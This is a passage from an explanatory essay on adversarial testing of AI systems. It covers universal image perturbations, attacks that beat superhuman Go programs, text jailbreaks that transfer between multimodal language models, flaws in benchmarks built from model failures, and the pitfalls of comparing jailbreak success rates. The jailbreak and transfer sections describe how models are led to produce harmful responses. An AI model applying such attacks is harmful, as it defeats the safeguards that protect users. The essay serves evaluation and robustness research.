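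The objection still holds in part, because a better method could lower a measured cost curve, just as it could lower FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate. The newest results therefore call for caution. The 9.0% for SecOPD comes from the paper that introduced it, and He and colleagues were likewise testing their own defence when they found that no attack they tried exceeded 10%. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had also passed adaptive tests by their inventors.

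An attack can also cost much more to find than to use. If the first attacker spends $14,000 and publishes the result, everyone else can copy it for almost nothing until the developer responds. And the curve stops at the largest budget the testers tried. That may be enough for a company worried about ordinary fraud, where halving the number of successful attacks roughly halves the losses. It is not enough when a single success could be disastrous and the attacker might be a government, because the relevant budgets are then larger than any the testers could afford.

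## Failures shared by many inputs or many models

An adaptive attack often produces one input that one model gets wrong. To find out whether the error has a wider cause, a tester can keep part of the attack fixed and vary the rest, for example by applying the same change to other pictures or giving the same altered picture to another model.

### Orders between the two extremes

Let x be an ordinary input, let v be a change that the threat model allows, and let F(m, x + v) mean that model m fails on the changed input. Few attacks always work, so "most" replaces "every" in several places.

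| What the attacker finds | Order of quantifiers | What it suggests about the source |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change for each input and model | for every m and most x, ∃v F(m, x + v) | Possibly nothing more than many unrelated errors |
| One change for most inputs of a model | for every m, ∃v, for most x, F(m, x + v) | Something in the model that affects most of its responses |
| One changed input for most models | for most x, ∃v, for most m, F(m, x + v) | Something the models share, or a mistake in the answer key |
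| One change for most inputs and most models | ∃v, for most m and most x, F(m, x + v) | Something the models share that affects most of their responses |

A teacher marking sums reasons similarly. If each pupil gets a different sum wrong, carelessness could explain it. A pupil who fails every sum that involves carrying has probably misunderstood carrying. If the whole class gets question 7 wrong, the textbook may be unclear or the answers at the back may contain a misprint.

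### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that would alter an image classifier's answer on most photographs. Their program starts with no change and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current change doesn't alter the classifier's answer on a picture, the program adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the total if it exceeds a size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until the change works on a large enough share of the pictures.

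The researchers used 10,000 pictures to find each change and 50,000 others to test it. Each change could shift a pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255, which people hardly notice. The table gives the share of test pictures on which the classifier's answer changed.

| Network used to find the change | Answers changed on that network | Answers changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
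| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These figures include pictures that the network had already labelled wrongly, so they are not quite error rates. They are still far above the rate for random noise. In a separate comparison on CaffeNet, a random change altered 10% of the answers, and a universal change of the same overall size altered 85%. That comparison limited the total change rather than the change to each pixel value, so 10% is only a rough baseline for the table.

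A change that works on thousands of unrelated pictures suggests a common cause, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for it in the geometry of the classifier. For each picture, they calculated the direction of the smallest change that alters the answer. A picture of this size can change in about 150,000 independent directions, but the directions they found were concentrated in a small part of that space. They then took a random change confined to the 100 most important directions and tried it on pictures that hadn't been used to find those directions. It altered nearly 38% of the answers, compared with 10% for a random change without this restriction, so the proposed cause correctly predicted failures on new pictures.

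Training the classifier on particular changes did little to remove this cause. The researchers trained VGG-F further on pictures that contained ten universal changes, then searched for a new one. The new change altered 76.2% of the answers, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training and searching the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

### Features that predict the label

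Universal changes show that a network's errors are related, but they leave open why separately trained networks share them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many of these errors to the data. In their terminology, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

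𝔼[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

𝔼[inf_v y · f(x + v)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called "non-robust". It helps with ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can reverse it. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution are non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues asked whether real photographs also contain non-robust features.

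Researchers took each training picture, chose a new class for it, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give the new class. They then changed its label to match. A picture might still look exactly like a dog but carry the label "cat", so to a person the whole collection seemed mislabelled. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

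| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The 43.7% in the last row is lower than the other results but harder to explain away. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns visible shapes will call real dogs cats and get the test pictures wrong. A classifier can score 43.7% only by learning something from the tiny alterations that also occurs in pictures of real cats.

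Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. Training for accuracy rewards any such pattern. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on separate samples of similar pictures will tend to learn the same fragile patterns. To check this, the researchers trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures from the last row of the table. The original classifier's adversarial examples succeeded most often on the types that learned most from these pictures, as the explanation predicts, though five is a small number.

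Critics have questioned both the experiment and the theory. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the alterations might slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and found that a classifier could gain a little accuracy from this when the new labels were random. This effect can't easily explain the 43.7%, because in that experiment the visible features mostly point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a program should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. It concludes that they should not count as real features. The disagreement is partly about what "useful" should mean, and it doesn't overturn the finding that the features help to classify new photographs.

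Preetum Nakkiran raised a more damaging objection to any claim that features explain all adversarial examples. He constructed some that do not transfer to other models and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and calls failures that seem specific to one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

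The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Training a new network on the same data may remove a blind spot specific to the old weights. If the error comes from a predictive pattern in the data, the new network will probably make it too, and the developer then has to change the data or the training objective.

### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

The clearest case of a tailored attack revealing a widely shared weakness comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

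In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions, and learned only from its own moves.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the opponent. Because these wins could be blamed on an odd scoring rule, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The opponent then lost all 1,000 games.

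Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo explored 4,096 positions per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting.

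More search helped KataGo, but it took large increases to reduce its losses. The opponent beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Each of the two higher settings had 50 games. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The opponent is bad at Go in general and loses to human amateurs, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player that amateurs can beat should win almost no games against superhuman programs, so even these few wins suggest a shared weakness. The opponent was also at a disadvantage in these games because it planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo.

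People adapted the strategy much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The same expert beat Leela Zero, and other players beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. The weakness was therefore far more common than we would expect from the win rates of 6.1% and 3.5%.

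The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would normally make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin received two extra stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Its account of the second game describes Shin protecting his initial lead with careful, conventional play.

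Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's activity was fairly similar for both positions at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in the same channels. A more direct test would be to alter only those channels and see whether the errors disappear.

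### Retrained and redesigned programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents against later versions of KataGo and against two defended programs of their own. One had gone through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

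| Program | Opponent | Positions explored per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round program | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round program | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
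| Nine-round program | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the opponents in the table used some form of the ring strategy. To people, the variations look minor and are about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned about one variation carried over poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This strategy won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

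Retraining did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained opponent of the nine-round program stopped improving after 1,401 days of processor time and still won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions per move. But a developer who tested only against the original opponent would have judged several of these programs much too favourably.

The vision transformer's losses also rule out one proposed cause, the use of convolutional networks. The earlier vulnerable programs all used these networks, which combine information from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that they judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses and may never learn to exploit them. In a comment on *Beyond the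 Board*, the team's summary of the work, a reader withdraws an earlier suspicion about convolutions and suggests that some of the newer attacks delay the damage until it is too far ahead for the network to predict.

The type of network may still affect how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million human games. From 24 prepared ring positions, the original opponent won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would own the stones in the ring. The researchers had not fitted either network to the attack, so the improvement in evaluating rings looks real. But they did not train a new opponent against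 the mixed network, and the vision transformer had also seemed nearly safe until an opponent was trained against it.

In 2026 KataGo adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that analysis is much stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but this evidence concerns ordinary positions. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing in a confused way, even after giving the programs nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a recorded test, so it remains unclear how well the newest networks handle rings.

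### Why a loss at Go is informative

No practical program plays Go perfectly, so every program has some opponent that could beat it. This is no more surprising than every chatbot having some test item it fails. A single loss may not involve a mistake. If the rules forbid ties and repeated positions, one colour can always force a win from the start, though nobody knows how, so a perfect player with the other colour would still lose to another perfect player.

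A high rate of losses is different. Let W(a, m) be the share of games that opponent a wins against program m when each plays both colours equally often. A perfect player wins every game with the favourable colour, so no opponent can win more than half the games against it. The exploitability of m is

max_a W(a, m) − 1/2.

If an opponent wins 97% of games under these conditions, the exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, all of it due to the program's mistakes. The opponent makes only legal moves, and the rules that decide the winner, unlike a diagonal key, don't depend on the program.

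The amateurs who beat the opponent are evidence that better play is within reach, because they avoid the trap with far less skill than KataGo has in other positions. The calculation alone would not show this, since perfect Go may be beyond any computer. Tseng and colleagues add that Go, unlike Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, involves no fundamental conflict between performing well and being robust, because a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

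Wang and colleagues also had to rule out the possibility that the opponent was simply a better player than KataGo. They looked for a cycle in which the opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the opponent. A generally stronger program would not lose to amateurs, so the cycle is good evidence that the opponent exploits a specific weakness.

### Transfer between language models

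An attack developed on one language model sometimes works well on others and sometimes hardly at all. Earlier researchers had found that jailbreaks hidden in pictures barely transferred between models that accept both pictures and text, even when they searched for a picture that worked on eight models at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) studied 16 such models, each of which joins an image network to an existing language model, but searched for text jailbreaks instead. Some succeeded up to 100% of the time on models that the search had not used, about as often as on the original ones. Some evidence suggested that they transferred better between models built on the same family of language models.

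The paper's explanation is that a text attack gives every model the same words, and many models have learned to respond to those words in similar ways. An attack through a picture may instead depend on how one model represents the picture internally, and another model can represent it quite differently. The contrast with universal perturbations is less surprising because those only had to change an answer such as "dog" to any other answer, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a whole harmful response.

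Picture attacks can still transfer in some settings. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes highly transferable attacks on leading models that accept several kinds of input. These attacks don't require access to the models' weights.

When an attack fails to transfer, the second model may still be just as weak. The universal change that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found on VGG-F altered only 42.1% of VGG-19's answers, but the one they found on VGG-19 altered 77.8%. Likewise, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's prepared attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks developed on them.

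An attack that defeats model A but does not transfer to model B still shows a failure in A. The cause may be a weakness specific to A's weights, in which case researchers learn little from it about language models in general. But a company that deploys A usually runs the same weights for all its users, so an attacker who finds the weakness can use it against every copy.

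## Test sets collected from a model's failures

Testers often collect many of one model's failures into a set and then give the whole set to other models. The model that produced the failures is called the reference model. The set is an adaptive test for the reference model but a fixed test for models that played no part in the selection, so the reference model's score can mean something different from theirs.

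Testers build these sets in two ways. In adversarial filtering, they start with a pool of items and remove those that the reference model gets right. In adversarial collection, people write new items, see at once how the reference model responds, and keep trying until it fails. ANLI (2020) used adversarial collection. Over three rounds, people wrote pairs of sentences to try to make a model misjudge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Each later round used a model trained on examples from the earlier rounds.

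### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best-known recent set, contains 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on leading language models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and the organisers and other experts made the final selection.

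Most models at first scored below 10%, according to *ReThinker* (2026). By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). In August 2026, the two highest scores on *All evaluations*, a results page from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, were 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5.

The filter made low first scores almost inevitable. If a tester removes every question that the leading models can answer, those models will do badly on the rest, even if they could answer 95% of the original pool. The later rise in scores is more informative because the newer models weren't used to select the questions. But Claude Fable 5's 55.5% is still a score on questions that earlier models got wrong, so it may be far from the share of all expert questions that the model can answer.

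### Failures by chance

A language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose it answers a question correctly half the time. A tester who tries the question once has an even chance of seeing a failure and adding the question to the set. If the question is added, the model will get it right on about half of later attempts, even though neither the model nor the question has changed.

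The effect on a whole set can be large. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time. Its average score is 80%. A single run produces about 200 failures, half of them on questions it sometimes gets right. If the tester makes these 200 questions into a test set and counts the model's original answers, it scores 0%. On a second run it gets about 50 right and scores 25%. An identical copy of the model, tested for the first time, would also score about 25% and would seem 25 points better than the original.

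Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a model fails item i with probability qᵢ, its failure rate when it retakes the collected set is about

Σ qᵢ² / Σ qᵢ,

which here is (100 + 50)/(100 + 100) = 75%.

Some recent results let us estimate how common chance failures are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The model was right on 47.3% of attempts and got 55.9% of the questions right at least once. So about one in six failed attempts was on a question the model got right on another try. For the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash, the share was 29%.

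Failures on easy questions are even more likely to be intermittent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models succeeded on 96–98% of single tries, but on average they got every answer right in only 85.8% of task families. Google DeepMind, which built the test, is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). If a contributor sees a model fail such a task once, the model may well succeed on the next try.

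A developer can also inflate a score by trying many prompts or settings on the same questions and reporting the best result, which will tend to be a lucky one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores reported this way were consistently biased upward.

### Faulty answer keys

A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so a test set collected from a model's failures also collects errors in the key. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model gets 90% of the other 950 right. It gets 95 of those wrong. If its answers never match a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on all 50 items with wrong keys. The collected set then has 145 items, of which 34% have wrong keys. A model that gets 98% of the 950 right misses only 19 of them, and the share of collected items with wrong keys rises to 72%.

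| Reference model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items in the set | Faulty items in the set | Faulty share | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 79% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 66% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 28% |

In general, if a share e of the pool has wrong keys and the reference model's accuracy on sound items is a, the faulty share of the collected set is

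e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

A model's wrong answer can match a wrong answer key, especially on yes-or-no questions, and the question is then not collected as a failure. This makes little difference when the model is accurate. At 90% accuracy, it lowers the share of collected questions with wrong keys from 34% to 32%.

A pool with few enough wrong answers in its key for a weak reference model may therefore have far too many for a strong one. These errors also limit how high a later model can score by answering correctly, as the last column shows. With the strongest reference model in the table, a later model that answered every question correctly would score 28%, and it could score higher only by repeating the question writers' mistakes.

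### Unequal treatment of models

A test set collected from one model's failures is harder for that model than for others, even if the answer key is perfect and the model failed no item by chance. Suppose models A, B and C each fail 100 of 1,000 items and so score 90% on the pool. B fails 40 of the items that A fails, and C, which shares most of its training with A, fails 80 of them. On a set made from A's failures, A scores 0%, C scores 20% and B scores 60%. If the set is made from B's failures instead, A scores 60% and B scores 0%.

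To see where the bias comes from, write A's lead over B as

(items that A passes and B fails) − (items that B passes and A fails).

Items that both models pass don't affect the lead, so a tester can drop them. But dropping everything that A passes also removes the items that A passes and B fails, so every remaining item on which the two models differ counts against A. The tester can avoid this by keeping every item that at least one of the two models fails. A third model may fail items that both of them pass, so comparing it fairly with them requires the full pool.

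### An experiment with 18 reference models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They used four datasets and 18 language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, all tiny by today's standards. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

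They filtered with a program called AFLite, which does not require a complete run of the reference model on the test. They first trained the reference model on a small part of the data and recorded its internal representation of each item. AFLite then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of those representations. It removed every test item that enough of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few items qualified for removal. In most cases the first round removed more than half of the test items.

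The filtered tests were harder. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest reference model. Scores on the two common-sense datasets fell less, perhaps because the models were not as good at them to begin with.

The ranking of the models also changed with the reference model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues note that some instability is expected, because when filtering leaves all the scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. This explains the noise but doesn't make the rankings more useful for choosing between models.

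Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it took a test filtered with a version of itself. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise can't explain such consistent drops, since no model rose. The tested models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering and shared only a starting point with them, so the penalty applied to close relatives of the reference model.

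For MNLI and SNLI, Phang and colleagues could also check how five people had labelled each item. People had mostly agreed on the items removed in the first round, but the stronger the reference model, the more they had disagreed about the items that remained. The researchers could not tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Mislabelled items should make up a larger share of what remains as reference models improve, because a better model correctly answers, and so removes, more of the correctly labelled items.

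Test sets that people wrote to make a model fail gave similar but weaker evidence. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the type of model the writers had tried to defeat, scored well below it. Lack of ability alone would have left it at chance, so its score reflects how the writers chose the items. There were too few such sets to draw a firm conclusion.

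### Recent sets whose makers checked

These distortions are not always large. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a test of whether chatbots treat users differently because of their sex, race or religion. An AI model wrote questions, revised them and kept those that drew the most biased responses from a target model. The researchers took several precautions:

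- They ran the search against five different target models and left all five out of the final comparison.
- They sampled three responses to each version of a question, so that a single unlucky response counted for less.
- They checked every question by hand and removed those that were badly worded, irrelevant, too similar to others or openly asked for different treatment.

Staab and colleagues then compared nine other models. If the questions had exploited quirks of particular model families, relatives of the five targets should have done worse on questions aimed at their own family. The study found no significant difference. This doesn't rule out a small penalty, but one as large as in the 2021 experiment would probably have been visible. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, whose families were not used in the search, also showed much the same pattern of biases as the others.

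The filter used to build a Japanese test of medical ethics could have had the opposite effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a harmful question in *JMedEthicBench* only if at least two of five models refused it. Refusing was the right response, so any bias from this filter should favour those five models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, did very well on the finished test, with safety scores above 9 out of 10 throughout the conversations. But so did Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't used in the filter, so Sonnet's result may just reflect its developer's safety training. The two models are closely related, though, and these scores alone can't rule out an effect of the filter.

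A test can also be hard without any reference model. For *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 problems about recent findings in materials science and fixed the questions and answers before running any model on them. The best general-purpose model scored 53.7%, and all five models that the researchers analysed failed the same 129 problems. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the problems, the same model came first in 97% of the samples. So a test set can leave plenty of room for improvement and still give a stable first place.

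But anyone who now studies only the 129 unsolved problems is selecting problems by failure. On 81 of them, at least three models gave the same wrong answer. The models may share a misconception, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. If 5% of the 330 keys were wrong and no model's answer matched a wrong key, problems with wrong keys would make up about 13% of the unsolved ones.

### Regrading the physics questions

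In September 2026, a team of physicists, Ansari and colleagues, reported how often apparent failures on physics benchmarks were the model's fault. They examined six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of that exam's 202 text-only physics questions, then reviewed the 98 for which no answer was marked correct. The question or its answer key was faulty in 86 cases, the automated grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model had made a mistake in only eight.

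Some of the faults were simple. One question asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. The writer had the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

| Benchmark | Faulty items found | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
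| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 of 56 checked | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |

In the first row, GPT-5.6-Sol got about 96 of the 202 questions right before the audit and about 91 of the remaining 116 afterwards. Its score rose because the number of questions fell. The reviewers had looked only at questions the model failed, so if its answer matched a wrong key, that question stayed in and still counted as correct. Removing faulty questions only from those a model failed tends to inflate its score. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the excluded questions correctly. The scores of other models also suggest that the inflation was limited. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7%, although the reviewers did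 not use its answers to pick questions.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of expert questions about the physics of materials, provides cleaner evidence. Reviewers checked all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones instead of discarding them. The score still rose by 26 points.

Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 failures from Humanity's Last Exam, and in 13 cases they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault. A third reviewer decided those cases. Even if the model had been at fault in all 13, at least 77 of the 98 failures would still have come from faulty questions or grading.

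Because 86 of the 202 questions were faulty, a model that solved every sound question and never matched a wrong answer key would score 57%. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47% was only about 10 points below that. At least 43% of the questions were faulty, compared with at least 13–26% in the three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises and exams. This fits the idea that filtering for questions that models fail concentrates wrong answer keys, but it doesn't prove it, because new expert-level questions are also harder to write without mistakes.

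Faulty questions explain only part of the increases in the other rows. PHYBench's grading program compares the form of two expressions, and it gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had the equal expression √6P/18. Grader errors like this accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench failures the experts reviewed. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 checked questions after the experts had worked out their own answers and changed the grading, but before anyone repaired the questions.

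FutureHouse, a research organisation, also audited Humanity's Last Exam and estimated in 2025 that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked and revised the exam. Ansari and colleagues report that scores rose substantially after the corrections. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of how it compiles its overall index. The index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 1,000 questions.

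### Why testers still collect failures

When every leading model scores 98% or 99% on a test, their ranking depends on a handful of questions, and most of the cost of running the test goes to questions they all answer correctly. A harder test can show the differences between models again. Humanity's Last Exam did this for a while, despite its faults. Models scored between 10% and 55% on it, which left room to see newer models improve, while scores on older knowledge tests were already above 90%.

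Collecting failures also reveals faults that nobody thought to look for. After the physics audit, 462 questions remained, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered 45 of them correctly at most once in four attempts. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On one question, it found the three correct numbers every time but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, as the question asked. On another, it ignored a special case that the question explicitly allowed. Neither error comes from ignorance of physics, and an average score would not have revealed them.

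Collecting a model's failures is also an efficient way to find mistakes in a test. The reviewers of the physics questions had to read only 98 failures to find 86 faulty items. This works best with a strong model, because faulty items make up a larger share of its failures.

### Remedies and their side effects

Retesting helps exclude questions that the model failed by chance. If the tester requires five failures in a row, a question the model gets right half the time has only a 3% chance of entering the set. The reference model's published score also needs to come from a new run, because the failures used to select the questions can't count again as evidence.

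But retesting makes the problem of faulty answer keys worse. In the example with 145 failures, suppose that 55 of the 95 sound items drop out because the model sometimes gets them right. The 50 faulty items stay because a correct answer to them is always marked wrong, so their share rises from 34% to 56%.

Using several reference models has the same side effect if an item is kept only when all of them get it wrong. Five models that are each right on 90% of the sound items might leave only 2% that all of them get wrong, which would bring the share of faulty items to 72%. Phang and colleagues expected combining reference models to spread the penalty more evenly, but not to solve the problem of disputed labels. Staab and colleagues kept the reference models out of the final ranking, which removes the penalty for those models, though related models may still be at a disadvantage.

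Human checks are most useful after the filter, when the faulty items are concentrated. They also have to be thorough. Humanity's Last Exam had two stages of review after its filter, and many wrong answer keys still survived. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked each reviewer to outline an approach before reading the official solution, which makes reviewers less likely to accept a mistake in it. Checking a random sample of the items that the model passed would also show how many wrong keys the audit had missed. Where people reasonably disagree about the answer, Phang and colleagues suggest that models should predict the range of human answers instead of matching the majority.

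A tester can check whether a collected failure belongs to a wider weakness by writing new questions that target the suspected common cause, and keeping them whether or not the model fails. If GPT-5.6-Sol tends to answer a similar question instead of the one asked, it should do so on new problems in which two similar quantities are easy to confuse. Because the tester did not select the new questions by whether any model failed them, they allow a fair comparison between the reference model and other models.

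Testers should also publish the size of the original pool and how many items the reference model failed. A set of 200 failures could come from a pool of 1,000 items or one of 100,000. The two sets could be equally difficult, but the model failed 20% of the first pool and 0.2% of the second.

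## Comparing models that each faced a different test

A test set collected from one model's failures can be unfair to that model, but every model gets the same questions. When testers attack two models separately, each model may face inputs that the other never sees. If the attacks achieve 60% of their goals on model A and 40% on model B, model A may be less secure, or it may have faced a better attacker, more attempts or a judge more willing to count an attack as successful. For similar reasons, the researchers who broke twelve published defences warned against ranking the defences by their results.

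Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which is defined by a distribution of harmful goals, a criterion for success, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two rates support a claim about relative safety if they meet two requirements. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a good estimate of its own probability (measurement validity).

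A medical trial would lack coherence if it compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, however many patients took part. It would lack validity if the hospital's records missed many of the deaths. Red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour needs neither coherence nor validity in this sense.

### Counting attempts

The main example in the paper is a 2023 study of jailbreaks for Llama 2. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. For the older method, the researchers generated a single response to each harmful request. For the new method they generated 392, picked the most promising with a scoring program, and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent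 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

So the two rates answer different questions, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

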